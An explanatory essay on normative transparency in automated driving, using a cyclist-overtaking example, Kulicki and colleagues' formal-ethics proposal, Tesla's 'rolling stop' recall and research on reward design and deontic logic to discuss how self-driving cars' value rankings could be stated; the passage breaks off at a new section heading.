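# Normative transparency in automated driving: stating the values and preference orders behind a car's actions

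## What a driving decision reveals and hides about values

Automated driving means that software controls a road vehicle in place of a human driver for part or all of a journey. The software constantly chooses between actions that differ in how safe, lawful and quick they are, so it ranks these qualities against each other, whether or not anyone meant it to. Normative transparency means stating the values behind the system's choices and the order in which it prefers norms and outcomes. *Towards a Formal Ethics for Autonomous Cars* (Kulicki, Trypuz and Musielewicz, 2018) proposed it as a remedy for cars whose ethics outsiders cannot inspect. A company can publish a car's program code and data and still leave the ranking unstated.

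Five ordinary terms have fixed meanings here. A value is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as life, lawfulness or punctuality. A norm is a statement that requires, forbids or permits an action, such as "do not cross a solid centre line". An action is something the car can do next. An outcome is what follows from an action, described in enough detail to compare it with the outcomes of other actions. A preference order ranks norms, actions or outcomes, and any two of them may be ranked one above the other, tied or not comparable.

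The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's next path. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) describes the loop it belongs to. Sensors, maps and positioning data give the car a picture of its surroundings, including obstacles, people and street signs. A program then calculates possible courses of action and picks the one with the best outcome. The car carries it out, and the loop starts again. To pick the best outcome, the program needs some measure of better and worse, and values enter the decision through that measure.

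### A cyclist and a solid line

A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road where drivers may not legally cross the solid centre line. The oncoming lane is empty. The car can stay behind the cyclist, pass wide by moving partly into the oncoming lane, or squeeze past inside its own lane.

| Action | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | none | none | 20 s |
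| Pass wide | none | 15 m | 2 s |
| Pass narrowly | 0.6 m | none | 2 s |

The clearance shortfall is how far the gap between car and cyclist falls below the gap that counts as safe. The figures are invented. Real drivers weigh more than these three things, but three are enough to show the difficulty. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) also mentions courtesy, environmental impact and urgency.

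No action does best in every column, so the car has to give something up. If it follows the cyclist, it keeps the full gap and stays on its own side, but takes 18 seconds longer than if it passed. If it passes wide, it saves the time and leaves the cyclist enough room, but breaks a traffic rule. If it passes narrowly, it saves the same time and stays within the line, but leaves the cyclist less room. Following is also a value choice, because it makes the passenger and any drivers behind wait. Each choice therefore implies a ranking of safety, law and time, at least for this stretch of road.

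The ranking is only partly visible from outside. Someone who sees the car follow the cyclist can infer that the delay counted for less than the drawbacks of the alternatives, but not whether the cyclist's safety or the traffic rule was the deciding reason. The car follows whether its developer ranks safety above law or law above safety, as long as time comes last. The two rankings would lead to different behaviour only in another situation, such as one where the cyclist swerves and the car can keep clear only by crossing the line. The operative ranking is the preference order that a car's behaviour shows, and the declared ranking is the one that its developer states.

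*Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, guidance issued in 2016 by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes nearly the same situation. A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and most states forbid drivers to cross the double yellow line beside it, so getting past it conflicts with legality and safety. The agency warned that programming may establish "an implicit or inherent decision rule" even where nobody intended an ethical preference. It wanted manufacturers to make such judgments consciously, together with regulators and road users.

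Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a version of the cyclist case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. In their scenario the passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, solid double lines forbid crossing, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first, were more flexible about the traffic rule, and were willing to trade off efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Those priorities rule out the narrow pass and leave a choice between following the cyclist and passing wide. The researchers found their experts largely through their own contacts and referrals, so the result is weak evidence of what the public would want.

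The same study explains why ordinary cases like this one have had less attention than they deserve. Official benchmarks compare an automated car with a "competent and careful" human driver in emergencies, such as when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. Avoiding that collision benefits everyone on the road, so the test mostly measures skill, whereas when the car is behind the cyclist, what benefits one person disadvantages another.

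### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the car passes a cyclist wide and a police officer asks why. The officer may want to know the mechanism by which the software produced the choice. An engineer would answer by describing the candidate paths and the procedure that compared them. Or the officer may want to know what caused the choice in this case. The answer would be that the cameras detected the cyclist ahead at a certain speed and no oncoming traffic, and those inputs led to this path. The officer may also want a justification, meaning the values that make it right, in the developer's view, to drive 15 metres over a solid line to save 18 seconds. Normative transparency provides this justification. Suryana and colleagues make the same distinction when they define "reasons" as considerations that justify an action, as opposed to whatever motivated it.

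An explanation of what caused a car's action can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the values behind it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's full attention, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. By December the agency was looking into 62 complaints, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. A car may run a red light because its software misread the signal, or because the software read the signal correctly but ranked saving time above obeying it. A bystander would see the same thing in both cases, but better perception would fix only the misreading.

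Sometimes the public does not even learn the cause. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deadly US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons.

Critics of secrecy often ask for the source code. Carmakers usually keep it private, and Holstein asks who besides the developers could understand so complex a system well enough to check it. Suppose the developer of the cyclist car published all of its code. A patient reader would find the procedure that generates and compares paths, and so learn the mechanism. The reader might also find the penalty for each metre over the line and, with enough work, calculate which action the car would take. That would reveal part of the operative ranking, but not whether anyone had weighed the traffic law against the passenger's time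 or had just kept the penalty that made the test drives look smooth.

A sensor log helps even less with justification. It records the cyclist's position and the car's speed and path, which help establish the cause. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, find no general rule about what an AI developer has to disclose, because that depends on what people want to judge. An investigator needs the log to judge whether the car braked in time, while a cyclists' association needs the ranking to judge how much of its members' safety the car will trade for speed.

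### Values in hand-set numbers

The ranking of values is hidden because developers build values into numbers they set by hand, and trained networks learn values from driving data. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) describes these as the explicit and implicit routes to giving a car human goals. Even on the explicit route, developers often don't state the values behind their numbers.

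Many planners compare paths with a cost function, a formula that gives each path a single number, where lower is better. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, uses a reward function, which reverses the sign so that higher is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that any such formula creates a ranking. If G(A) and G(B) are the total rewards for drives A and B, the formula ranks B above A exactly when G(A) < G(B), even if its designer never thought about either drive.

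Knox and colleagues tested reward functions by comparing the scores for two drives, one in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Practically everyone would prefer the second. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.) The designers presumably didn't want this result, which can arise when a car earns more points for progress over half the trip than it loses for the collision.

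The way people choose the numbers makes such accidents likely. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used much the same method. They multiplied each of several measurements by a weight and added the results to get a score, then adjusted the weights or the measurements until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the different aims of driving. These are research formulas, and a carmaker's own may be far better, but outsiders can't tell without access to them.

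Leaving a consideration out of the formula also expresses a preference, because the score then gives it no weight. In the cyclist example, a developer who forgot the table's clearance column would in effect rank the cyclist's safety last. The narrow pass would become the obvious choice, because it crosses no line and no other action is faster.

Even a setting that looks technical can reflect a value judgment. A car's computer can spend longer on a calculation and get a more accurate answer, or act sooner on a rougher one. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) connects this choice with the one between safety and efficiency, while granting that the two do not correspond neatly. It recommends making the choice public so that people outside the company can debate it.

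Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function called "rolling stop", which let cars already on the road go through an all-way-stop junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping first. The function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road leading in had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

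As a preference order, that list puts safety above time and time above strict compliance with the law. Tesla released the function in October 2020 and decided to disable it fifteen months later, after two meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered up to 53,822 vehicles, and the company knew of no related collisions or injuries. Tesla's report gives the speed threshold to a tenth of a mile per hour but doesn't explain why saving a few seconds should take priority over the duty to stop.

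### Values learned from driving data

Tesla has since replaced its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end neural network, a single trained system that takes in sensor data and operates the car's controls. The change came to city driving first, then to motorway driving in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). When Elon Musk showed an early version in August 2023, he said no line of code told the car to give cyclists clearance or to stop at a stop sign (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Almost none of the previous version's more than 300,000 lines of explicit control code remained. The network had learned from videos of people driving Teslas.

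Training of this kind adjusts a very large number of parameters until the network's output resembles the recorded drivers' behaviour. None of those parameters need represent "clearance" or "centre line". If most of the recorded drivers squeeze past cyclists inside their lane, the network will tend to do so too, and it will contain no penalty figure for an inspector to look up. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, argue that harmful effects of AI in general tend to emerge from the interplay of data and learning, and that a review of the code is very unlikely to reveal them.

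Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, holds that training on human driving gives a car values that match those of humans. In a post reproduced by the blog qwagrox, he wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. Teslarati reports his example of a car that must either drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment in which someone must decide whom a runaway tram will hit.

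He has a point about the difficulty. Hand-tuned formulas have a poor record, and drivers handle cases like the puddle every day without being able to state the rule they follow. But what drivers do is weak evidence of what they would defend. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted marker and drove on. Elluswamy cited Tesla data showing that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs, and Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. Tesla had once written down the preference for rolling through as a 5.6 mph threshold. The system seems to have learned that preference again from the recordings, this time without a threshold or list of conditions that anyone can read.

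Developers still make choices when they train a network on human driving. Musk said in the same demonstration that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve the driving, so somebody has to decide which recordings are good. The special training on stop signs was a decision to put the law above common habit, and Tesla could declare it. But much of what a network learns from its recordings reflects no such decision. To declare a ranking for that part, a developer must first find out which ranking the car already follows.

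## Why making the values explicit was proposed

Carmakers can easily put off the work of finding out which ranking a car follows and stating it. In July 2018, at a conference in Utrecht, the logicians Kulicki and colleagues argued that they shouldn't. The conference was on deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. Its announcement, DEON 2018's *14th International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2018), encouraged papers on "Deontic reasoning for responsible AI".

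Mohan (2022), in *Secure Autonomous Systems*, later put the paper on the reading list of a computer science course at George Washington University, and a student, Samantha McDonald, summarised it in slides. The outline below is based on her slides, not the paper itself, so some of the emphasis may be hers.

### From black-box cars to a preference order

Kulicki and colleagues begin by complaining that manufacturers control their cars with different technologies, combined in different ways, and that outsiders learn only whether a car works, not how it decides or which values guide it. They weigh this against the hoped-for benefits of up to 94 percent fewer accidents, more mobility and less pollution. The 94 percent figure is an upper limit. It probably comes from an NHTSA estimate of the share of crashes in which a driver's action was the last event in the causal chain, and automated cars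 would prevent all of those crashes only if their software made no mistakes. Kulicki and colleagues also hold that the public doesn't trust black-box cars, a claim that needs to be tested with surveys.

They ask whether a car can have an ethics before writing one for it. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment and, over time, changes it, produces an effect in it or exerts power on it. The definition includes three properties, which match those the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. Interactivity means that the agent and its environment act on each other, as when a cyclist swerves and the car brakes. Autonomy means that the agent can change its state without a direct prompt from outside. Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which it changes state. Many cars would probably not qualify as adaptive, since their software changes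 only when the company sends an update.

The paper then goes further and calls cars "players", meaning parties to the legal relationships of the road. It uses a scheme from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who paired each party's legal position with its counterpart in someone else. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing has a claim that the car give way, so the car has a duty to do so. A police officer directing traffic has the power to change what the car must do, and the car has a matching liability. Another driver can't cancel the car's right of way, so that driver has what Hohfeld called a disability and the car has an immunity. The paper adopts the "interest theory" of rights, under which a car needs only to have an interest in such a right, or benefit from it, to count as a player. Its interests might include protecting its passengers, itself and pedestrians, and avoiding crashes even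 if that means breaking traffic rules.

This is the weakest step in the argument. A pedestrian's survival benefits the pedestrian, not the car. The list makes more sense as values that a developer wants the car to protect. On that reading, the developer has the duty to state them, and nobody has to settle whether a car can hold rights. The last item is already a small ranking, because it puts avoiding a crash above obeying traffic law.

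A logician writing norms for a car needs a formal vocabulary for the things the norms are about, which computer scientists call an ontology. It lists classes of things, such as lanes and intersections, and the relations between them, so that a program can draw conclusions. The 2018 paper describes vocabularies for the environment (roads, places, objects outside the car), for the car (its type, sensors and engine) and for action. The action vocabulary contains basic driving actions, such as turning left, and social actions, such as "save the driver". A single movement of the steering wheel can be both, but only its description as saving the driver raises the moral question of who was not saved.

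*Core Ontologies for Safe Autonomous Driving*, by Zhao, Ichise and colleagues, describes a working system with closely matching vocabularies. They mapped part of Nagoya in Japan, with 111 intersections and 330 traffic lights, and stored the map as 36,424 short statements, such as that a certain lane belongs to a certain road. When the sensors detect another vehicle, the program adds that vehicle's speed, position and heading to these facts, applies the right-of-way rules and returns a decision such as "Stop" or "Give Way", which takes about 150 milliseconds on average. The planner then changes the path or stops the car.

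Kulicki and colleagues write their driving rules in the same language, the Semantic Web Rule Language, in which every rule has an if-part and a then-part. Their example is a car whose collision warning has gone off. If it is approaching an intersection, it must give way or move on, as the right-of-way rules require. If it is already at the intersection, it must stop and let the other cars go. If it is on a two-way lane, it must move to the left and give way to oncoming cars. (The left is the near side in Japan.) In simplified notation, with ∧ for "and", the rule for a car at an intersection looks like this:

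car(x) ∧ collisionWarning(x) ∧ atIntersection(x) → stop(x) ∧ giveWay(x)

Rules like this already contain a little ethics, since they treat whatever they forbid as wrong. They work as long as they leave the car at least one permitted action, but in a dilemma they can forbid every action available to it.

In a variation on the cyclist case, suppose one rule forbids the car to cross the solid line and another forbids it to come within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. A cyclist rides out of a side path, too close for the car to stop in time. Swerving would break the first rule, and staying in the lane would break the second. A program that applies the rules will derive both prohibitions but be unable to choose between them, because none of the rules determines which takes priority.

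The proposed remedy is to write values into the system as well, such as a preference for hitting another vehicle rather than a pedestrian. The car can then choose the least bad crash when it has no safe option. Normative transparency also lets people define one preference order over actions and the norms that govern them, and another over consequences. The two orders can disagree. For example, someone may rank the rule about the gap above the rule about the line and still think that passing at 1.4 metres does less harm than swerving across the road.

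The paper gives no such ranking, and its example of the vehicle and the pedestrian is only an illustration. It concludes that the task needs more powerful logical tools and lists basic requirements for them. Judging by the dilemma, the logic must at least hold two conflicting norms without breaking down and represent which has priority. The authors proposed a logic for conflicting norms a year later, in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019). McDonald judged that they had described the vocabulary well but glossed over the new ethical content. She is right about the ranking, but they had a reason for leaving it out.

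### A hierarchy of values that people can refuse

Kulicki's research team explained its reasons in a project description published by NCN, Poland's national science-funding agency. The team thinks a well-trained algorithm will usually avoid damage better than even a very good driver. Some situations still force a sacrifice, such as when the car must endanger either its passengers or passing pedestrians. People disagree about such cases, and the team does not claim to have the only right answer. It considers it crucial that designers "make clear what hierarchy of values they impose on their vehicles". Owners, other road users and the public could then accept or reject the cars, and lawmakers would know what they were regulating.

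The project's main hypothesis is that modelling cars and their surroundings in logic is a useful step towards specifying what people expect of the cars, and eventually towards agreement. The project does not rank the values itself, because that would make the decision for people. The team planned to draw on deontic logic, game theory, the formal study of argument, and logics whose conclusions can change when new information comes in. It recruited researchers from Poland, Germany, the United Kingdom and China to cover different points of view.

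Together, the paper and the project description make an argument with three premises: every driving program contains a ranking of values, the people it affects can't accept or reject a ranking they can't see, and a formal statement makes the ranking visible. If these premises are true, developers have good reason to state their rankings formally. Each premise is true in a narrower form than stated here.

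### A ranking in every program

Drechsler and Lüth (2019) argue in *Code is Ethics* that the ethics of any computer program's decisions are those of its developers, who encode them mostly without noticing. NHTSA's 2016 warning about unintended decision rules supports this view for cars. NHTSA named safety, mobility and legality as three aims that most drivers have. A driver can usually achieve all three at once, so an unintended rule matters when they conflict. Kulicki and colleagues cite the warning alongside material from Germany's transport ministry, whose ethics commission had reported in 2017.

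In an everyday example from Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, a car has a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, and its position in the lane affects who bears the risk. With invented figures, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If it moves 20 centimetres away from the truck, its passengers become a little safer and the cyclist less safe. A developer who tells the car to stay in the middle "for simplicity" is also choosing how to divide the risk between them.

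A program that chooses between actions can't avoid favouring some interests over others, but it need not contain one ranking that holds in every case. Suppose a car can follow a cyclist, pass wide or pass narrowly, and it passes wide. On an otherwise identical stretch of road, parked cars make the narrow pass impossible but leave the other two options unchanged, and the car follows. No single ranking of the three actions could produce both choices, because the first puts passing wide above following and the second reverses that order.

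A planner that gives every path a fixed score, calculated from the path alone, can't contradict itself in this way. If passing wide scores better than following, it still does when the narrow pass disappears. A neural network trained on human driving isn't guaranteed to be consistent, and neither are human drivers. The premise therefore holds in the weak form that every driving program makes value choices case by case, but some programs may have no consistent ranking to disclose. Their developers could still declare the ranking they were aiming for and report where the car departs from it, which people would have good reason to want to know.

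In September 2017 the US regulator NHTSA replaced its 2016 policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* and reduced the number of topics it wanted developers to document from fifteen to twelve. It dropped ethical considerations, privacy and vehicle registration, describing them as important matters for further discussion and research. Both documents were voluntary, so the change removed no legal duty, but NHTSA no longer asked developers how their cars resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality.

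### Consent to a hidden ranking

The claim that people can't accept or reject what they can't see is false if taken literally. A customer can refuse to buy a self-driving car, and a city can try to keep such cars off its streets, without knowing how the software weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time. People also take taxis without asking about the driver's ethics.

The comparison with taxis is limited because a taxi driver's values affect only one car, and anyone who objects to the driving can ask for reasons on the spot. A developer's ranking operates in every car that runs the software, often thousands of them, and a cyclist who has just had a close pass can't question it. While the ranking is secret, someone who likes the cars but thinks they pass too close can only oppose them altogether or put up with them. To demand a wider gap in exchange for a few seconds' delay, that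 person must first know that the developer chose closer passes to save time.

Even if self-driving cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, the values behind them still matter, because a lower total can hide a rise in injuries to one group. In a hypothetical town, 100 people a year are injured in traffic, 20 of them cyclists. After self-driving cars arrive, the total falls to 60, but the number of injured cyclists rises to 25. Most residents would call that a success, but the cyclists would want to know whether the rise was an unintended effect of the technology or the result of a ranking that put passengers first. They couldn't learn this from injury statistics. A stated ranking wouldn't settle the question by itself either, but they could check the cars' behaviour against it.

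In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, the philosopher Patrick Lin similarly recommends that developers make a car's ethics programming transparent, so that users and society know what to expect, and that they be able to defend it very well. He suggests that it would not be unreasonable to put a bicyclist's safety above that of drivers, since whoever brings a new risk into society should bear most of it. Somebody could object that a child in the back seat did not introduce the risk. Kulicki's team wants to make this sort of argument possible, and it can start only once developers have stated the ranking and their reason for it.

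Seeing a ranking still doesn't give anyone the power to change it. A buyer who dislikes it can choose another make, but a cyclist who dislikes it will still meet the car on the road. For people outside the car, disclosure matters mostly if a regulator, a court or a city council can act on their objections. The project description gives regulation of the cars as one reason for disclosure, but does not specify how an objection would reach the people who write the rules.

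### What a formal statement shows

A developer could disclose a ranking in ordinary language: "We put the safety of cyclists first, then the law, then the passenger's time." The 2018 paper calls for more than that. The strongest support for its view comes from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). Some engineers put ethical requirements into the costs and constraints from which a car calculates its path. *Algorithmic Ethics* points out that it is generally impossible to interpret at a high level what such a choice of numbers logically entails. A developer who lowers the penalty for crossing a line, for example, may not know whether the car will merely cross a little more often or start behaving in a way it never did before.

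Their method derives obligations from numerical values. They model the car as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another, and assign a value to each possible course of events. One action beats another if it leads to better results whatever the other road users do. The best actions are those that no other action beats. The car is obliged to bring something about if all its best actions guarantee it, and is permitted to do something if at least one of its best actions does it.

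One test of this approach used a published controller for merging onto a highway. The first result was that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions permanently, although that norm looks beyond dispute. In this logic, an agent can have a duty to do only what it can guarantee, and in the model another car could drive recklessly into it from nearly anywhere. Avoiding collisions is therefore a task for all the drivers together. A company that declared "our cars will never collide" would be promising something its cars could not deliver alone.

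Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that the other car mostly avoided collisions and their own car could choose whether to yield. When they weighted yielding heavily, it was the only best action at the critical point, and the car had an obligation not to collide in the next step. When they changed the weights, which were just a few numbers in a diagram, not yielding was also a best action. The car then lost that obligation and had permission to push ahead deliberately without the right of way. In another test, they treated the vehicle as an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. When they weighted the model in favour of considerate driving, the ambulance no longer had permission to leave early.

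Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also examined a published set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. They translated part of it into their logic and showed that it allows a car to facilitate an accident. Although the rules were public, some of their consequences were not apparent until someone derived them.

All this helps specialists. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) describes how a program could explain its reasoning to everyone else. In the paper's example, a car with a passenger called Roger can brake hard, hit an animal, hit a street lamp or hit a tree, and it hits the tree. The explanation lists the norms the program used and the principles for ranking them. Roger is a citizen, the safety of citizens' lives has the highest priority, and keeping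 Roger safe requires the car not to brake hard. The manufacturer's own preference, which applies where the law and public values leave it discretion, also favours hitting the tree.

The decision seems odd, since it is unclear why hard braking should endanger Roger more than hitting a tree. A reader can question it because the explanation states the norm linking his safety to the brakes. The explanation also separates what the law requires from what the manufacturer prefers. The premise about formal statements therefore holds up fairly well, with one large reservation, which is that the declared ranking may differ from the one the car uses.

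### Two wider accounts of transparency

Philosophers have proposed similar disclosures for AI systems in general. In *Transparency for AI systems* (2024), Stefan Buijsman defends a value-based approach, arguing that developers should disclose the values they considered and how far the system realises them. In *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò ask developers to explain an algorithm as something people made for a purpose, by stating its goals, providing a measure of how far it achieves them, and giving evidence for that measure.

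For the car behind the cyclist, a disclosure of Buijsman's kind might report that the developer considered safety, lawfulness and punctuality. It might add that the cars kept a safe gap in 99.8 percent of passes, crossed a solid line in 3 percent and lost 11 seconds per cyclist on average. (The figures are invented.) A cyclists' association could use these figures to compare companies or to ask about the other 0.2 percent of passes. But it couldn't tell from them whether the car would cross the line to protect a cyclist who swerved, because they come from the situations the cars happened to meet. For that, it would need the car's preference order. The order wouldn't show how often the cars succeed, however, since a company could truthfully declare that cyclists come first and still sell a car that detects them badly.

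In their account of design publicity, Loi and his co-authors say more about justification. They are wary of explanations that a company constructs after a decision, such as telling a rejected applicant which change would have produced a different answer, because these can give people a false idea of the values in the system. They would rather justify the design once, in public. They borrow from the American political philosopher John Rawls the idea that a fair procedure can make its results fair. In their view, if an algorithm pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree and its users apply it consistently, its individual decisions are justified, including some that rest on wrong predictions.

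Design publicity gives the developer an answer to a police officer who asks why the car crossed the line. The public can read the rule, and the car applies it consistently. That answer may not satisfy someone whom the car injured after misjudging a gap. Consistency shows that the car didn't single the victim out, but not that the developer was right to accept that rate of error. The answer therefore depends mostly on the "justifiable degree", for which there is no agreed figure for cars. Normative transparency requires less than design publicity because it covers the ranking but not the performance. It is also more specific, because a list of goals can leave out which goal takes priority when they conflict.

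### The case against formalising ethics

Some critics think that nobody should try to write ethics down for machines. They argue that good drivers, without consulting a list, leave more room when they notice that the cyclist ahead is a wobbling child or that the driver behind is getting impatient. Any set of formal conditions will omit some of what good drivers notice, and the car will apply its rules just as strictly to a case their author never imagined. Elluswamy's complaint that human values are hard to codify is an industry version of this objection.

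Formal notation can also make a ranking seem more authoritative than it is. Readers may mistake a line such as "safety > law > time" for a finding, when it is one company's decision. Describing cars as agents with duties may also encourage people to blame the car for its makers' decisions. The 2018 paper is open to this criticism because it describes cars as players. Drechsler and Lüth avoid it by attributing a program's ethics to its developers.

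The usual reply to developers who decline to formalise ethics is that their cars will still rank some interests above others, for example by leaving a cyclist a certain amount of room. Leaving the ranking unwritten hides it without changing how the car behaves. Learning the values from people doesn't avoid the problem, because the resulting car would still favour some interests over others. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes this approach, using reinforcement learning from human feedback to bring normative ethics into vehicles. In this method, people typically compare samples of a system's behaviour, and the software learns to produce what they prefer.

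This argument works well against the view that silence is neutral, but less well against the worry about the wobbling child. Writing a ranking down can change it, because a developer who must publish a rule will be tempted to choose one that is easy to publish, and to make the car follow it even where the old, unwritten behaviour was better. Tesla's "rolling stop" function shows the opposite danger, since its conditions were precise and the car could follow them, but the company did not have to defend them in public until the recall.

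The reply also leaves open how formal the statement has to be. "Cyclists first, then the law, then time" is already a declared ranking that anyone can understand, but it doesn't settle how much room is safe, or whether a gap that is one centimetre too small justifies driving 15 metres on the wrong side of the road. The developer can find out what the car will do in such a case before the public does.

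## Choosing what to rank and who ranks it

A developer who declares "cyclists first, then the law, then time" has chosen which values to list and whose ranking of them to use. This list leaves out comfort, courtesy and many other values. Developers can write the ranking themselves or take one from a parliament, a public survey, a team of researchers, the car's owner or people who compare recorded drives.

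### What belongs on the list

One way to draw up the list is to ask experts. Before showing their 18 experts the cyclist scenario, Suryana and colleagues asked them what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons.

| Category | What the experts had in mind |
|---|---|
| Risk and safety | Leave extra room when something blocks the view |
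| Regulatory compliance | Follow traffic rules, and log any red light the car runs |
| Social legitimacy | Drive in ways that others see as fair and courteous |
| Local norms | Give way as people in the region expect |
| Fairness and equality | Treat road users alike, whether rich or poor |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless stops |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking |
| Public acceptance | Drive so that passengers feel safe enough not to intervene |
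| Interaction with people | Slow down early to show a pedestrian that the car will yield |
| Environment | Keep traffic flowing to cut emissions |
| Continuous control | Monitor the road throughout the trip |
| Driver vigilance | Don't rely on a human staying alert |
| Handing back control | Warn the driver in good time |

Some of these categories aren't values in their own right. Monitoring the road is a means to safety, and the last two categories matter only while a human may have to take over. Other categories overlap. Passing too close to a cyclist is dangerous, looks discourteous and makes the public less willing to accept the cars, so a developer who adds up penalties for safety, courtesy and acceptance may penalize the same pass three times.

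A short label such as "safety" can also hide a disagreement. In the cyclist scenario, some experts gave safety as a reason to follow, because overtaking is risky. Others gave it as a reason to overtake, because a car driving slowly behind a cyclist disrupts traffic and can make the road more dangerous. A developer who puts safety on the list therefore has to specify whose safety is meant and from which danger.

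Suryana and colleagues asked the experts what the car would do in this scenario, and some volunteered what it should do. Only one said it should follow the cyclist, and that was the only expert with a background in the legal side of automated driving. Several said it should cross the double line, for instance to keep traffic moving or because a car that stays close behind makes the cyclist uncomfortable. One British expert thought overtaking would be legal anyway, since UK law allows drivers to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph.

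With so few opinions, a different mix of professions could easily have changed the balance. The interviewers also asked the experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority by importance. Those answers would be more direct evidence about the order of values, but the researchers have left them for a later paper.

A long list is also hard to put in order. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, collected 19 driving rules for a benchmark, a standard test for driving software. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ priority orders, counting those that leave some rules unranked. The researchers therefore sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups instead:

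- safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
- road compliance
- safety-enhancing rules, which promote safer and smoother traffic
- precautions against risks that may arise later
- social interpretability, meaning that others can predict what the car will do
- progress towards the destination
- passenger comfort

Seven groups of rules can be ranked in 5,040 strict orders, and people can sensibly argue about whether progress should ever outrank road compliance. The drawback of grouping is that every rule in a higher group takes precedence over every rule in a lower one, so whoever sorts the rules into groups has already settled part of the ranking.

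### Crashes or everyday driving

Which values to rank depends on the situations the ranking is meant for. Much of the debate has been about crashes modelled on the trolley problem, in which the car can't save everyone. Suryana and colleagues agree with critics who consider such cases a poor guide to real driving. These critics argue that cars will rarely have to choose between lives but will constantly face smaller conflicts, such as how fast to approach a crosswalk with poor visibility.

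Small risks add up across a fleet. Suppose its cars pass cyclists a million times a day, and a slightly narrower gap adds a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a death to each pass. On average, one more cyclist would die every hundred days, though no single pass would look like a dilemma.

Defenders of the crash cases reply that a rare event can still happen, and that there will be no time to deliberate when it does. A simplified case also isolates one factor at a time, as a laboratory experiment does. "Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles", a 2020 article by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, defends the use of such cases, although Suryana and colleagues count him among the critics.

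Researchers behind the Moral Machine, a large online survey about crash dilemmas, see such a dilemma as a simplified picture of how a car distributes risk over its lifetime. One of them, writing in Behavioral Scientist, imagines two car models after millions of miles on the road. In accidents with the first, 80 percent of the dead are cyclists and 20 percent are passengers. With the second, those percentages are reversed. Comparing the models also requires the total number of deaths. If the first model kills 10 people and the second 40, each has killed eight cyclists.

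Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, tested whether people care about the same things in "critical" traffic scenarios, where serious harm is likely, as in "non-critical" ones, where it isn't. They gave 100 people scenarios and asked them to rate how relevant various considerations were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

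| Consideration | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may have to change with the situation and that a fixed, universal hierarchy is inadequate. Their figures don't quite show this, because one strict priority order could produce both columns. Someone who always puts avoiding injury first would care little about the paintwork when a life is at stake. They would care much more about it when nobody is in danger, because then only the lower-ranked values distinguish the options.

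The critics have the better case about which preference order to write first. An order for everyday driving has to include life and injury, so it covers crashes at least in part, whereas an order that covers only whom to save in a crash doesn't help a car behind a cyclist.

### An order set by law

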